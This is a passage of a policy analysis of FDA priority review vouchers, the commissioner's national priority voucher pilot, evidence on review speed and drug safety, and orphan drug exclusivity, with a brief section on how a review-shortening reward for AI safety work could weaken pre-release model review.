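Gosnell and colleagues reviewed this research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and concluded that vouchers were unlikely to have had a large and consistent effect but might have had a small one. Foundations were also funding work on tropical diseases at the time. Gosnell and colleagues found that the Gates Foundation supplied about 5 percent of research spending on 13 eligible drugs between 2007 and 2021. Neither Aerts and colleagues nor the FDA researchers controlled for that money.

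There are good reasons to expect vouchers to have a small effect on research. Aerts and colleagues doubt that a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would reorganise its research around a voucher that might sell for $68 million. Murray Lumpkin, who spent 25 years at the FDA before joining the Gates Foundation, told Gosnell and colleagues that companies are wary because the benefit is not guaranteed. If the FDA asks for more work on the drug that uses the voucher, the company can lose the four months that the faster review was meant to save.

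Gosnell and colleagues also tried to estimate the program's value from one drug, pretomanid, which the nonprofit TB Alliance developed for drug-resistant tuberculosis. They assumed that the voucher brought the drug forward by three months and valued the resulting health gain at about $54 million. The figure would be $214 million if the voucher had saved a year and $21 million if it had saved five weeks. They had little confidence in any of these numbers. They thought TB Alliance, which had large grants from the US government and the Gates Foundation, would have developed the drug without a voucher.

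### Rare diseases in children

Rare pediatric diseases have a better comparison group than tropical diseases do, because rare adult diseases pose similar problems for drug companies but don't qualify for vouchers. *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) compared drugs for rare pediatric diseases with drugs for rare adult diseases. After Congress created the pediatric program in 2012, the rate at which new pediatric drugs started or completed clinical testing did not change. The rate at which drugs moved from Phase I to Phase II, the first trials designed to see whether a drug works, rose significantly.

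The increase did not continue into later stages, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Rare Pediatric PRV Program Not Linked to Uptick in New Drugs* (Brennan, 2019). Gosnell and colleagues, however, see weak evidence, at about 90 percent confidence, that drugs moved faster from Phase II to Phase III. The data ended in April 2018, less than six years into the program, so few drugs that companies started because of the voucher could have finished testing. The result is consistent with the voucher making companies more willing to continue with drugs they already had, but it gives no sign that they looked for new ones.

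The study's most striking figures do not by themselves show that the vouchers worked. Healthcare Economist, a blog, reports that 68 percent of eligible pediatric drugs had moved on from Phase I within three years, compared with 51 percent of rare adult drugs, and interprets this as a sign that the program succeeded. This compares two groups of drugs, not the years before and after the program began. The pediatric drugs were also more likely to be the first of their kind, and could have moved faster for reasons unrelated to vouchers.

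Most of the people who study vouchers had taken a side before there were data. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine who has criticised vouchers since 2008, co-authored both the 2017 tropical disease count and the pediatric study. Kesselheim (2024) told a House committee that there was "no rigorous evidence" that the pediatric voucher brings new drugs into clinical testing. He and Ridley both describe the pediatric study accurately, but Ridley, who helped to invent the voucher, cites the study's Phase I result in the voucher's defence.

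Patient groups prefer to judge the vouchers by counting treatments. *Impact of the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2024), from the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), reports that the FDA had awarded 53 vouchers for drugs against 39 rare diseases by April 2024, and that only three of those diseases had any approved treatment before the program. NORD published the report while campaigning for the program's renewal and credits the program with helping to spur all 53 treatments.

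That count has no comparison group, so it would look the same if scientific progress alone had produced every drug. The rule that a drug must improve significantly on existing treatments also helps explain the figure of three out of 39, because an improvement is much easier to show where no treatment exists. Vouchers would therefore tend to go to drugs for diseases without treatments even if the program had no effect on research.

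NORD also points to 569 drug candidates that the FDA designated as treatments for rare pediatric diseases between 2012 and 2022. Few of them have earned a voucher. Endpoints News' *Only a small fraction of rare pediatric designations have led to vouchers* puts the share at 7 percent, citing an FDA analysis. Requests for designation have surged in years when the program was due to expire. The surges show that companies want vouchers, but companies can file requests before a deadline without starting new research.

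Some of the rewarded drugs earn enough to raise doubts about whether they needed the help of a voucher worth $100 million. Ian Liu and colleagues studied 36 drugs that received pediatric vouchers between 2017 and 2023. Craven (2024) reports their results in *Drugs in rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program have similar revenue*. Mean worldwide revenue was $363 million in the first year after approval, $621 million in the second and $850 million in the third. The median price of treatment was about $789,000 a year.

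The averages leave out many of the drugs. Liu and colleagues had first-year revenue for 26 of the 36 and third-year revenue for only 19, and a few big sellers can pull up a mean. Revenue also varied widely. Drugs that health agencies rated as highly beneficial averaged $759 million in first-year revenue, compared with $243 million for those with low ratings, though only 17 of the 36 had a rating. Companies also decide whether to develop a drug years before they know what it will earn, so high sales don't prove that the investment looked safe when the company made it.

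Liu and colleagues also found that, of the 13 drugs that used vouchers and had a rating, nine offered low therapeutic benefit. If most of these drugs add little to existing treatments, patients gain less from the faster reviews than the original proposal assumed.

### What the recipients say

The seven drug sponsors that GAO interviewed were much more positive about vouchers than the statistical studies were. Three said vouchers were important for funding development, and one of them said the program supported its decision to bring to market a drug already under development. A small nonprofit said it relied entirely on selling its voucher to make its drug available to patients. The only one of the seven that fits this description is Medicines Development for Global Health, which developed the river blindness drug moxidectin.

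These companies have an interest in praising the program, which is one reason to discount their answers. GAO also chose only sponsors that had earned, bought or used a voucher, so it could not hear from companies that considered working on a tropical disease, estimated what a voucher was worth and decided against it. Six of the seven said only that the voucher was "a factor" in their decision, which does not show whether they would have stopped without it.

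The seven academic researchers GAO asked about the tropical disease program had less at stake, and they disagreed. Two called the incentive "not significant" and two called it "somewhat significant". One researcher said that many sponsors had received pediatric vouchers for drugs they would have produced anyway. For medical countermeasures, GAO cites a 2018 study by Sinha and colleagues, which found that 25 of the 26 products in clinical trials already had direct or indirect public funding.

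What companies and investors did with their own money is better evidence, and the history of individual drugs provides some.

### Old drugs, first filings

In *Priority without progress*, Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026) traced all 14 products that earned a tropical disease voucher between 2007 and 2024. Five had been in use for about a decade or more in countries where the disease occurs. The table lists these five and two newer drugs, with dates from Goh and colleagues and Gosnell and colleagues.

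| Drug | Disease | First use against it | FDA approval | Voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artemether-lumefantrine | Malaria | 1999 | 2009 | Novartis used it |
| Bedaquiline | Tuberculosis | 2012 | 2012 | Janssen used it |
| Miltefosine | Leishmaniasis | 2002 | 2014 | Sold for $125 million |
| Benznidazole | Chagas disease | 1971 | 2017 | Sold, price undisclosed |
| Moxidectin | River blindness | 2018 | 2018 | Sold, price undisclosed |
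| Triclabendazole | Liver fluke | 1986 | 2019 | Novartis used it |
| Nifurtimox | Chagas disease | 1970s | 2020 | Not known |

Goh and colleagues put the median gap between first approval or use in an affected country and FDA approval at 8.7 years in their abstract and 9.7 years in their results section. Neither figure can be the median for all 14 products. Seven of them had no clear record of use in an affected country before the FDA approved them, so their gap is zero or less. The shortest gap among the other seven was about three years, for the sleeping sickness drug fexinidazole. The median of 14 products is the average of the seventh and eighth shortest gaps, which here are at most zero and about three years, so it can't be more than about a year and a half.

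Both published figures must therefore leave out some of the newer products. This matters because Goh and colleagues conclude that the program "primarily rewarded regulatory filings for long-established therapies". Their own data show something closer to an even split between a group of very old drugs and a group of mostly new ones. A product can also be new to the regulator without being new to science. The cholera vaccine Vaxchora, which earned a voucher in 2016, is a new formulation of a vaccine sold in Europe in the 1990s. The company behind it specialised in vaccines for Western travellers, and its voucher sold for $290 million.

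The first voucher went to Novartis for Coartem (artemether-lumefantrine), which had been on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines since 2002. To win FDA approval in 2009, Novartis submitted eight of the 20 studies it had sponsored between 1993 and 2007. The voucher can't have prompted this research, because the company had finished it before the program began.

Unlike Novartis, which had done its own research, Knight Therapeutics received a voucher for a drug that others had developed. Miltefosine began as a cancer drug in the 1980s. The World Health Organization's tropical disease research programme and the company Asta Medica turned it into a treatment for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that can kill, with trials from 1996 and approval in India in 2002. Paladin Labs, a Canadian company, bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008 and later applied for FDA approval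 using trials it had not conducted. When another company took over Paladin in early 2014, Paladin's chief executive founded Knight, which inherited the drug. The FDA approved it that March, and Knight sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million.

Knight's finance chief said getting FDA approval cost about $10 million. Including the price of the drug, the owners had spent less than $20 million. A Knight employee later co-wrote *The Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher* (Berman and Radhakrishna, 2017), which praises the program's "spectacular financial compensation".

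Patients gained very little. Goh and colleagues put the price of a course of miltefosine at about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan. Asian health programs faced shortages and minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules, and registrations reportedly lapsed in parts of Africa and Latin America. The voucher law did not require Knight to fix these problems.

A voucher can start a race to file for approval of an old drug, as it did with benznidazole. Roche introduced the drug in 1971 for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, but no company had registered it in the United States. Once Chagas disease became eligible for vouchers, the first company to win FDA approval for the drug could receive one. In 2015, Martin Shkreli planned to buy rights to benznidazole to revive KaloBios, a failing biotech company that had done none of the work on the drug.

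KaloBios's plan fell through. In 2017 the FDA gave the voucher to Chemo Research, which was working with the Mundo Sano Foundation and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a nonprofit developer. The partners pledged half of their profits from selling the voucher to charitable work, including access for patients. This was a much better outcome than a KaloBios monopoly, but it depended on who won approval first, because the law treated the competitors alike. In the United States, where about 300,000 people have the infection, the number of people getting the drug rose from fewer than five a month to 13.

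### Moxidectin and bedaquiline

The best evidence that a voucher caused research comes from moxidectin, a drug vets had used against parasites since the 1990s. The World Health Organization's research programme wanted to develop it for river blindness, but the programme's industrial partner withdrew in 2011. Medicines Development for Global Health, a nonprofit, took over and raised $13 million from the Global Health Investment Fund, which expected to recover its money through the voucher. The investment helped the nonprofit meet regulatory standards and apply to the FDA.

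An investor's decision to commit $13 million before the outcome is clear is better evidence of what it believes than any interview. Even Olliaro and Torreele (2024), who sharply criticize the program in *The priority review voucher*, concede this case. The success was still modest, because the fund supplied only about a fifth of the total. The two partners had put in about $15 million each and the earlier company perhaps $20 million. Patients were also slow to benefit. Medicines Development for Global Health hoped to spend the proceeds on distributing the drug, but after repaying its investors it spent the rest on extra trials that the World Health Organization required. Gosnell and colleagues found no sign that anyone had shipped the drug by 2023.

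The investors have since told Ridley that they would not do it again. They had expected the voucher to sell for $200 million, but when it was sold in 2019 the usual price was about half that. The recent recovery in prices might change their minds, but an investor has to guess the price many years ahead.

The evidence for bedaquiline is weaker, although the drug matters more. In 2012 it became the first new type of tuberculosis treatment in nearly five decades. Ridley and co-authors report an account from an unnamed source inside Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that developed it. According to the source, some in the company wanted to drop the drug after Phase II for more profitable projects, and its supporters kept the project going partly by pointing to what a voucher would be worth. This testimony again comes from someone with an interest in the matter, and from only one person.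 But it describes a specific decision, and a voucher could plausibly tip a close decision on a drug that had already shown promise.

If the account is right, the public got a valuable drug. Goh and colleagues cite Johnson & Johnson's figure of about 800,000 courses of treatment in more than 150 countries. The public also paid a lot for it. In *Public investments in the clinical development of bedaquiline*, Gotham, McKenna and colleagues (2020) estimate that Janssen gained $300 million to $400 million in extra revenue by using the voucher on a successful psoriasis drug, and that the company itself spent $90 million to $240 million on bedaquiline.

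That comparison is imperfect because extra revenue is not all profit, and the spending figure leaves out failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years. With those included, Gotham and colleagues estimate that Janssen spent $292 million to $772 million. Janssen itself has said about $500 million but gave no breakdown. Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation, funded the study and employed three of its authors. The study used average trial costs where Janssen would not share its own. On any of these figures, the voucher covered a large part of Janssen's spending. The company also kept the right to sell the drug, and campaigners spent years pressing it to lower the price.

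Moxidectin and bedaquiline are the only two of the 14 products with specific evidence that a voucher changed a decision. If vouchers changed no other decisions, the government awarded seven vouchers for each drug it gained, worth about $700 million at $100 million apiece. This estimate is pessimistic because there may be other cases that nobody has described, but it shows how quickly a reward becomes expensive when most recipients would have done the work anyway.

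### The critics, the inventor and the proposed repairs

Olliaro and Torreele count four rewarded drugs that involved no innovation, and consider Vaxchora useless in countries where cholera is common. They accept that moxidectin, fexinidazole, bedaquiline and pretomanid brought real medical benefits, but think DNDi would probably have pursued fexinidazole and the children's version of benznidazole without a voucher. Their main complaint is that a company receives its voucher when the FDA approves the drug, whether or not anyone who needs the drug can get it.

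Olliaro and Torreele also object that the program works better when drug prices are higher, because a voucher is worth most to the maker of an expensive drug. They think a public health policy should not depend on high prices, and they advised Europe not to copy it. They describe the mechanism fairly, but the program does not set those prices and only lets a company start charging them sooner.

Ridley told Gosnell and colleagues that he was certain vouchers had encouraged research, but that the effect weakened as the price fell to $100 million. At that price, he said, "you need the voucher plus something else", such as foundation money. He called miltefosine a wasted voucher and the only one he could think of where most of the value went to the company rather than to patients. He conceded that the designers had at first got eligibility wrong for old drugs, but said that the "low-hanging fruit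 has now been plucked". There can't be many unregistered drugs of this kind left, so he is probably right that the problem will shrink. But a government designing a new reward would still face it, because there would be finished work that someone could submit.

The obvious fix is a novelty test. Aerts and colleagues would refuse a voucher to any product already licensed outside the United States, which would also reduce the supply of vouchers and support their price. But one sponsor warned GAO that companies might then hold a drug back from the countries that need it most until the FDA had approved it. Ridley has suggested a rule for Europe that avoids most of this problem. A drug would lose eligibility only if another strict regulator had approved it more than two years earlier.

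US law already contains a weaker test. According to GAO, an application for a tropical disease voucher must include at least one new clinical study that is essential to approval and that the applicant conducted or sponsored. The applicant must also confirm that it had not submitted the study to certain foreign regulators before September 27, 2007. This should stop another company from earning a voucher with other people's trials. An old drug can still earn one, as nifurtimox did in 2020 after about half a century of use. One argument for allowing this is that a new trial can show that an old drug works in children or in combination with another drug. Two of the groups GAO interviewed thought such research could benefit patients.

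Access conditions would address the complaint about patients. Ridley wants access plans that state where a company will register the drug and who will distribute it, so that the public and sympathetic employees can hold the company to them. Goh and colleagues would repeal the tropical disease program, but if Congress keeps it, they would tie vouchers to registration in affected countries or to affordable prices. A company has little to lose by breaking such promises once it has sold its voucher, and three groups told GAO that the FDA might lack the staff or authority to enforce them.

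Others would restrict who can earn a voucher. One sponsor and one researcher suggested to GAO that only developers in financial need should qualify. Ridley disagrees because large companies have scale and expertise and are "vulnerable to being publicly shamed". For pediatric vouchers, Liu would limit eligibility to conditions so rare that a drug can't earn a reasonable return, or make the voucher depend on the drug's sales in its first few years. The sales test seems fairer because it would exclude drugs that sell well, but a company would not know whether it had earned a voucher until years after approval. The small developers that most need the money would find that wait hardest to finance.

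None of these changes would tie the size of the reward to the value of the drug. The voucher for a travellers' cholera vaccine sold for $290 million, while Goh and colleagues list a price of $105 million for the one awarded for pretomanid. Most of that difference comes from the timing of the sales. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, asked Gosnell and colleagues whether the award could depend on how many people the drug treats. He also recalled a government economist's remark that the voucher's "only merit" was that it "obfuscated the cost". Basing the reward on the number of patients would remove some of that merit, because once officials are measuring how much good a drug does, they could pay for it in cash.

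## Discretionary vouchers and the risks of faster review

Congress set the conditions for earning a priority review voucher, and FDA officials have little choice about awarding one once a drug meets them. In June 2025 the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV), which officials can award at their discretion. The agency promises companies that receive one a decision on their drug in one to two months.

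### How the commissioner's voucher works

The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five national priorities: responding to public health crises, developing breakthrough therapies, meeting large unmet medical needs, manufacturing domestically and improving affordability. A product needs to serve only one. Companies apply with a statement of up to 350 words, but officials have also offered vouchers to companies that never applied.

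| | Priority review voucher | Commissioner's voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Acts of Congress | The FDA's general powers |
| How a company gets one | Wins approval for an eligible drug | Officials select it |
| Target for review | About 6 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Drug that benefits | Any, including another company's | One of the company's own |
| Resale | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Expiry | None | About two years |

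The ban on resale keeps the fastest reviews for drugs that officials consider worthy, but it also excludes some of the companies the program is meant to encourage. Brookings' *FDA’s new Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher has lofty goals. Can it deliver?* points out that a maker of generic injectable drugs might expand its US factories but have no new drug to use a voucher on.

The promised one to two months does not cover the entire review. According to the FDA's *FAQs*, a company must submit its manufacturing data and draft labelling at least 60 days before the complete application, or 120 days if the agency expects to inspect foreign sites. Brookings estimates that the whole process takes 120 to 150 days. Many of the chosen drugs would probably have qualified for a six-month priority review anyway, so the voucher would save them only one or two months.

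Brookings values that saving at most at $35 million to $70 million. Across 44 known sales, companies paid an inflation-adjusted average of $140 million for a priority review voucher, which saves four months, so they paid about $35 million per month saved. Brookings argues that the true value is well below $70 million because shortening an already short review matters less, but this is doubtful because a month of earlier sales is worth about the same whether the review falls from ten months to nine or from six to five. Makary's own estimate of more than $100 million is plausible for a drug that would otherwise have had a ten-month review.

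### Rewards for finished work

The FDA planned to award no more than five vouchers in the first year, but it awarded nine in the first batch, in October 2025, and 22 by May 2026. CSPI's *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a submission to the FDA by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, lists them all. The recipients include a gene therapy for deafness, two obesity drugs, an old antibiotic made in the United States and three treatments related to psychedelics. Bedaquiline, which had already earned Janssen a tropical disease voucher, received another for its use in young children.

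After the first batch of vouchers, BioCentury's *FDA picking winners and losers through voucher program* (2025) called the voucher more of a reward than an incentive. If the FDA gives a voucher to a drug that has already finished its trials, the public may get the drug sooner, but the voucher can't have caused the research.

The promise of a very fast review pushes the FDA towards choosing drugs whose development is nearly finished. Reviewers can decide within two months only if the application is nearly ready, and staff recommended some of the early drugs because they could vet them quickly, according to *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026). In December 2025 the agency gave a voucher to a combination treatment for the blood cancer myeloma because its late-stage trial results were strong. In May 2026 it announced a voucher for the cancer drug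 Bizengri three days before approving it.

Rewards for past work can still encourage future work if other companies can see what earned them and expect the same treatment. Priority review vouchers also went to many old drugs, as Goh and colleagues found, but any company could read the law to learn what would earn the next one. Companies have much less information about what earns a commissioner's voucher. CSPI could find no stated reason for 13 of the 22 awards. Public Citizen's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) notes that the FDA added affordability to its criteria in October 2025, four months after announcing the program. The agency published its guide to selection the following January, after awarding 18 vouchers. Even the drug industry's trade groups have asked for more transparency.

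Suppose a company is considering a trial with a one-in-five chance of leading to an approved drug. If approval would earn a priority review voucher worth $100 million, the voucher adds $20 million to the trial's expected return. Now suppose the company can only hope for a commissioner's voucher worth $70 million to its drug. If officials choose one in four deserving drugs and the program has an even chance of lasting until the drug is ready, the expected value is:

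0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × $70 million = $1.75 million

The probabilities are made up, but the calculation shows how much discretion and political uncertainty can shrink a reward. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reports that Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, asked whether any company would plan five years ahead around "what is essentially a press release".

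The program lasted barely a year. Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the council of political appointees that oversaw the reviews has stopped functioning, and that FDA leaders have told companies they can still apply but their applications will not advance. The health department maintains that the pilot is ongoing and that the FDA is refining it after a public hearing in June. Career scientists now manage the timetables for the nine drugs still in the program.

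A revival would need a commissioner who supported it. In November 2026 the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton. In *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, Gardner (2026) expects this to leave the choice of the next commissioner to a Congress controlled by Democrats, who include some of the program's harshest critics. Congress could still write the voucher into law when it renews the FDA's user fees, which it must do by the end of September 2027.

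### Favoritism and the FDA's defense

Ten of the 22 vouchers went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. This doesn't prove favoritism, because the large companies that made deals also have many drugs to put forward. The timing of some awards is more suspicious. Perrone reports that FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk before the president's news conference announcing price cuts on their obesity drugs. In April 2026 the president ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and the agency announced three vouchers six days later.

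The vouchers may well have encouraged price cuts here rather than research. Brookings warns that companies had a strong incentive to promise as much as they could, while the FDA could not bind them to those promises. A company might also offer a factory it was going to build anyway. Large companies can make bigger promises than small ones, because they have more factories to build and more drugs to discount. Brookings recommends making the commitments legally binding and letting the FDA take back the benefit if a company breaks them.

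The FDA defends the program by saying that the faster process hasn't changed the standard for approval. Voucher drugs must meet the same legal requirements as any other, and the usual review teams evaluate them. The council of senior officials only makes a recommendation, and the relevant FDA center decides. Troy had doubts about how long the program would last, but he thinks the law gives a commissioner broad discretion to reorganise reviews.

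Discretion also has advantages. Officials can respond to a new disease without waiting for Congress, and they can refuse to reward an old drug that happens to qualify. A sensible official might have refused Knight Therapeutics its voucher for miltefosine, which others had developed. But companies can learn from such decisions only if officials publish their reasons.

Perrone's account of the early reviews, based on interviews with seven current or recently departed staff, is hard to reconcile with the FDA's description. Perrone reports that senior officials voted on approvals and staff reviewers had no vote. The agency's drug director declined to sign approvals under the program because of doubts about its legality, and the principal deputy commissioner then declined too.

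Those doubts arise because Congress never authorised the program, so the FDA relies on its general authority to carry out the drug laws. Grail Sipes, a former FDA official writing in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), thinks a rival company could sue if the FDA refused it a voucher or moved reviewers away from its application. The company could argue that the agency treated similar companies differently, departed from past practice without explanation or used criteria that Congress never intended. Courts have also deferred less to agencies' readings of the law since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision.

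### Missed deadlines and disputed decisions

By January 2026 the FDA had postponed decisions on four of at least seven voucher drugs under review, according to internal documents seen by Reuters. One was Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, which was already approved for some patients. The FDA had planned to decide by November 21 whether to approve it for more patients, but delayed the decision after reports of serious side effects and a death that the agency considered related to treatment.

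CSPI calculates that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the voucher, with a range of 3 to 189 days. These figures don't measure how long the reviews took, because some companies had not yet applied for approval when they received a voucher, while others already had applications under review. CSPI has asked the FDA to publish the time from application to decision.

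By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, and for several of them the program saved eight months or more, according to McGovern. Some of these savings may be overstated. Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, told Axios that some reviews of new uses for existing drugs would probably have taken less than ten months without a voucher.

A voucher did not guarantee approval. In February 2026, after about four months, the FDA rejected bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a disease that makes sunlight painful. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* explains that the drug lowered the level of the chemical that causes the disease, but the trials did not show that patients with lower levels could tolerate more sun. In BioSpace's *Disc’s FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner’s Vouchers*, Peter Pitts, another former FDA official,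 said the rejection showed that "the system works".

It is better than approving a drug on weak evidence to meet a deadline. But the FDA knew about the evidence when it awarded the voucher, so it promised a very fast review to an application that wasn't ready for one.

Political attention can also hurt the company that receives a voucher. According to CSPI, Sanofi tried to take Tzield out of the program because of interference by Tracy Beth Høeg, then the acting head of the FDA's drug center. Public Citizen cites a memo in which Høeg's successor described repeated intervention in the review and overruling of career staff, in this case to block approval. A company that fears such interference might refuse a voucher even if it were free.

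### Does faster review let more problems through?

The best evidence on review speed and drug safety comes from the FDA's ordinary deadlines. Since 1992, the agency has committed to target dates for its decisions in return for user fees from drug companies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then began to bunch just before those dates. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

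Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Both estimates are very imprecise because these events are rare. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the journal, but Carpenter and other co-authors found a similar pattern in 2012.

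A later study suggests that deadline pressure may affect drug safety more than review speed does. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) examined 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, while drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the others.

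A likely explanation is that reviewers finish easy applications early and are still arguing about the hard ones when the deadline arrives. If so, the good record of quick reviews doesn't mean the FDA could safely rush a difficult application.

Studies of review times in general disagree about whether faster review makes drugs less safe. Mary Olson, in *The Risk We Bear* (2008), linked faster reviews to more serious adverse reactions. Grabowski and Wang found no such link in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008). Henry Grabowski also co-invented the priority review voucher.

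Critics of the commissioner's voucher tend to cite a 2017 study by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim that compared drugs from the FDA's expedited programs with other drugs. CSPI reports that the expedited drugs had a 38 percent higher rate of safety-related label changes after approval. Public Citizen cites the study's 48 percent figure, which is for the most serious changes, those to boxed warnings and to the list of patients who should not take the drug.

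But some expedited programs also accept smaller trials or less direct evidence of benefit. The extra label changes could therefore result from weaker evidence at approval rather than from faster review. None of these studies isolates drugs that used a voucher.

Defenders of vouchers reply that priority review shortens the deadline without changing the standard of evidence. This is a good answer for ordinary priority review vouchers, because they put a drug on a schedule that reviewers routinely use. Of the 50 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, 28 had a six-month priority review.

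That answer is weaker for a review of one or two months, because reviewers need time to check whether a company has met the standard. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program* notes that a compressed review leaves less time to investigate anomalies, look for problems in subgroups of patients or consult outside advisers. The senior council could receive its background material as little as three days before discussing a drug, with the decision due one or two weeks later.

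Perrone reports that Lilly wanted the FDA to spend one week, rather than the usual 60 days, checking whether the application for its obesity pill was complete. They settled on two weeks. When reviewers pointed out gaps in the application, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

Fast reviews also take reviewers away from other drugs. In 2016, FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office that pediatric vouchers interfered with their ability to set priorities by public health need. The commissioner's voucher concentrates reviewers' work further. CSPI cites news reports that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time. About a fifth of the drug center's staff had left over the previous year, leaving fewer people for everything else. Studies of the voucher drugs' safety would not include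 patients waiting for other drugs.

### When a reward for AI safety would defeat itself

A voucher for AI safety work could reduce safety overall, because the regulator would shorten a safety review in return for the work. A voucher for malaria drugs doesn't have this problem, because the FDA gives up some of its reviewers' time in return for a medicine.

Suppose 10 percent of new AI models have a dangerous flaw and a full pre-release review catches 80 percent of those. Two models in a hundred then reach the public with a flaw. A developer does safety work that lowers the chance of a flaw in its model to 8 percent, and the government rewards it with a shorter examination that catches only 60 percent. The chance that a flawed model gets through rises from 2 percent to 3.2 percent. The reward defeats its purpose whenever:

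p₁(1 − d₁) > p₀(1 − d₀)

Here p is the chance that the model has a flaw and d is the share of flaws that the review catches, before (0) and after (1) the reward. With these invented numbers, the safety work would have to halve the chance of a flaw just to offset the weaker review.

The comparison is even worse for the voucher if the developer would have done the safety work anyway, because the risk would then have been 1.6 percent without a voucher. If the voucher can be resold, the shorter examination might go to a model that had no extra safety work, and its risk would be 4 percent. The highest bidder would also probably be a frontier developer in a hurry to release a very capable model, which is the kind that most needs a careful examination.

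Resale looks better if the rewarded work helps all developers. Suppose a developer publishes a method that lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 to 9 percent in each of twenty models, and one of those models gets the shorter examination. The expected number of flawed releases falls from 0.40 to 0.38. A shared method can therefore justify a weaker review of one model, but the government would need to be confident that other developers would use the method and that a flaw in that model would not be unusually harmful.

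The objection does not apply if the voucher only shortens the wait for review. If a model would have spent six weeks in a queue, moving it to the front leaves the examination as good as before. In the first example, the developer's safety work would reduce the risk from 2 percent to 1.6 percent. Other developers would wait longer unless the voucher's user paid for extra examiners and the government could find and train them.

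Developers could also save time by submitting evidence early, as the FDA requires for its commissioner's vouchers. If the safety work included well-documented tests of the model under review, examiners could check the results and repeat only some of the tests. But tests of a different model would be a poor reason to shorten the review.

Given the evidence on FDA deadlines, a voucher should probably promise an early start to the review rather than an early decision. Examiners who found something worrying could then take as long as they needed. Developers would pay less for that promise, because an early start doesn't guarantee an early release, which is what earns them money. If the government hired enough examiners to clear the queue, reviews would be faster for all developers and the voucher would be worthless.

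## Orphan drug exclusivity and the problem of defining what qualifies

Market exclusivity, unlike faster review, is valuable even when there is no queue. Since 1983, the United States has used it under the Orphan Drug Act to reward companies that develop drugs for rare diseases. FDA officials have little discretion over who gets it and mainly decide whether a disease is rare enough. The Act's history therefore shows how companies respond to a fixed definition.

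### How the act works

A company first asks the FDA to designate its drug as an orphan drug. It describes the drug, names the disease and provides evidence that fewer than 200,000 people in the United States have it. A drug for a more common disease can also qualify if the company shows that US sales could not be expected to cover the drug's costs.

Designation gives the company a tax credit for its clinical trials, and the company keeps the credit even if the drug fails. The credit covered 50 percent of trial costs until Congress cut it to 25 percent in 2017, so a $100 million trial now costs the company $75 million after the credit instead of $50 million. The US Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion that year. The company gets the seven years of exclusivity only if the FDA approves the drug.

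The limit of 200,000 people has little science behind it. Bagley and colleagues quote a government inspector who called it "an arbitrary ceiling" based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. Congress has never adjusted it. The US population has grown by more than 90 million since 1984, which has lowered the limit from eight or nine people in 10,000 to about six. The number of people with multiple sclerosis has since passed the limit, and the FDA last designated an orphan drug for the disease in 1991.

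Japan and the European Union passed similar laws in 1993 and 2000. The table uses figures from Bagley and colleagues.

| | Limit | Exclusivity | Help with research costs | Approvals to February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 200,000 patients | 7 years | 25% tax credit | 496 |
| Japan | 50,000 patients | 10 years | Up to 50% reimbursed, plus a 6% tax credit | 236 |
| European Union | 5 in 10,000 people | 10 years | Varies by country | 87 |

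European law lets regulators shorten the ten years of exclusivity to six if a drug proves profitable enough, but as of 2019 they had never done so, according to Bagley and colleagues. The EU's reform of its medicines law makes the period depend more on what the drug achieves. *The EMA as a potential driver of competitiveness of orphan medicines* (Gomez-Ferreria, Garcia-Muñoz and Zwiers, 2025) describes the text under negotiation that October. That text cut the standard period to nine years, or five for a drug whose active ingredient was already in established use. A company could earn an extra year for meeting a high unmet need, another for launching in every member state, and up to two more for new rare-disease uses. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the wider reform that December.

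### When exclusivity adds to a patent

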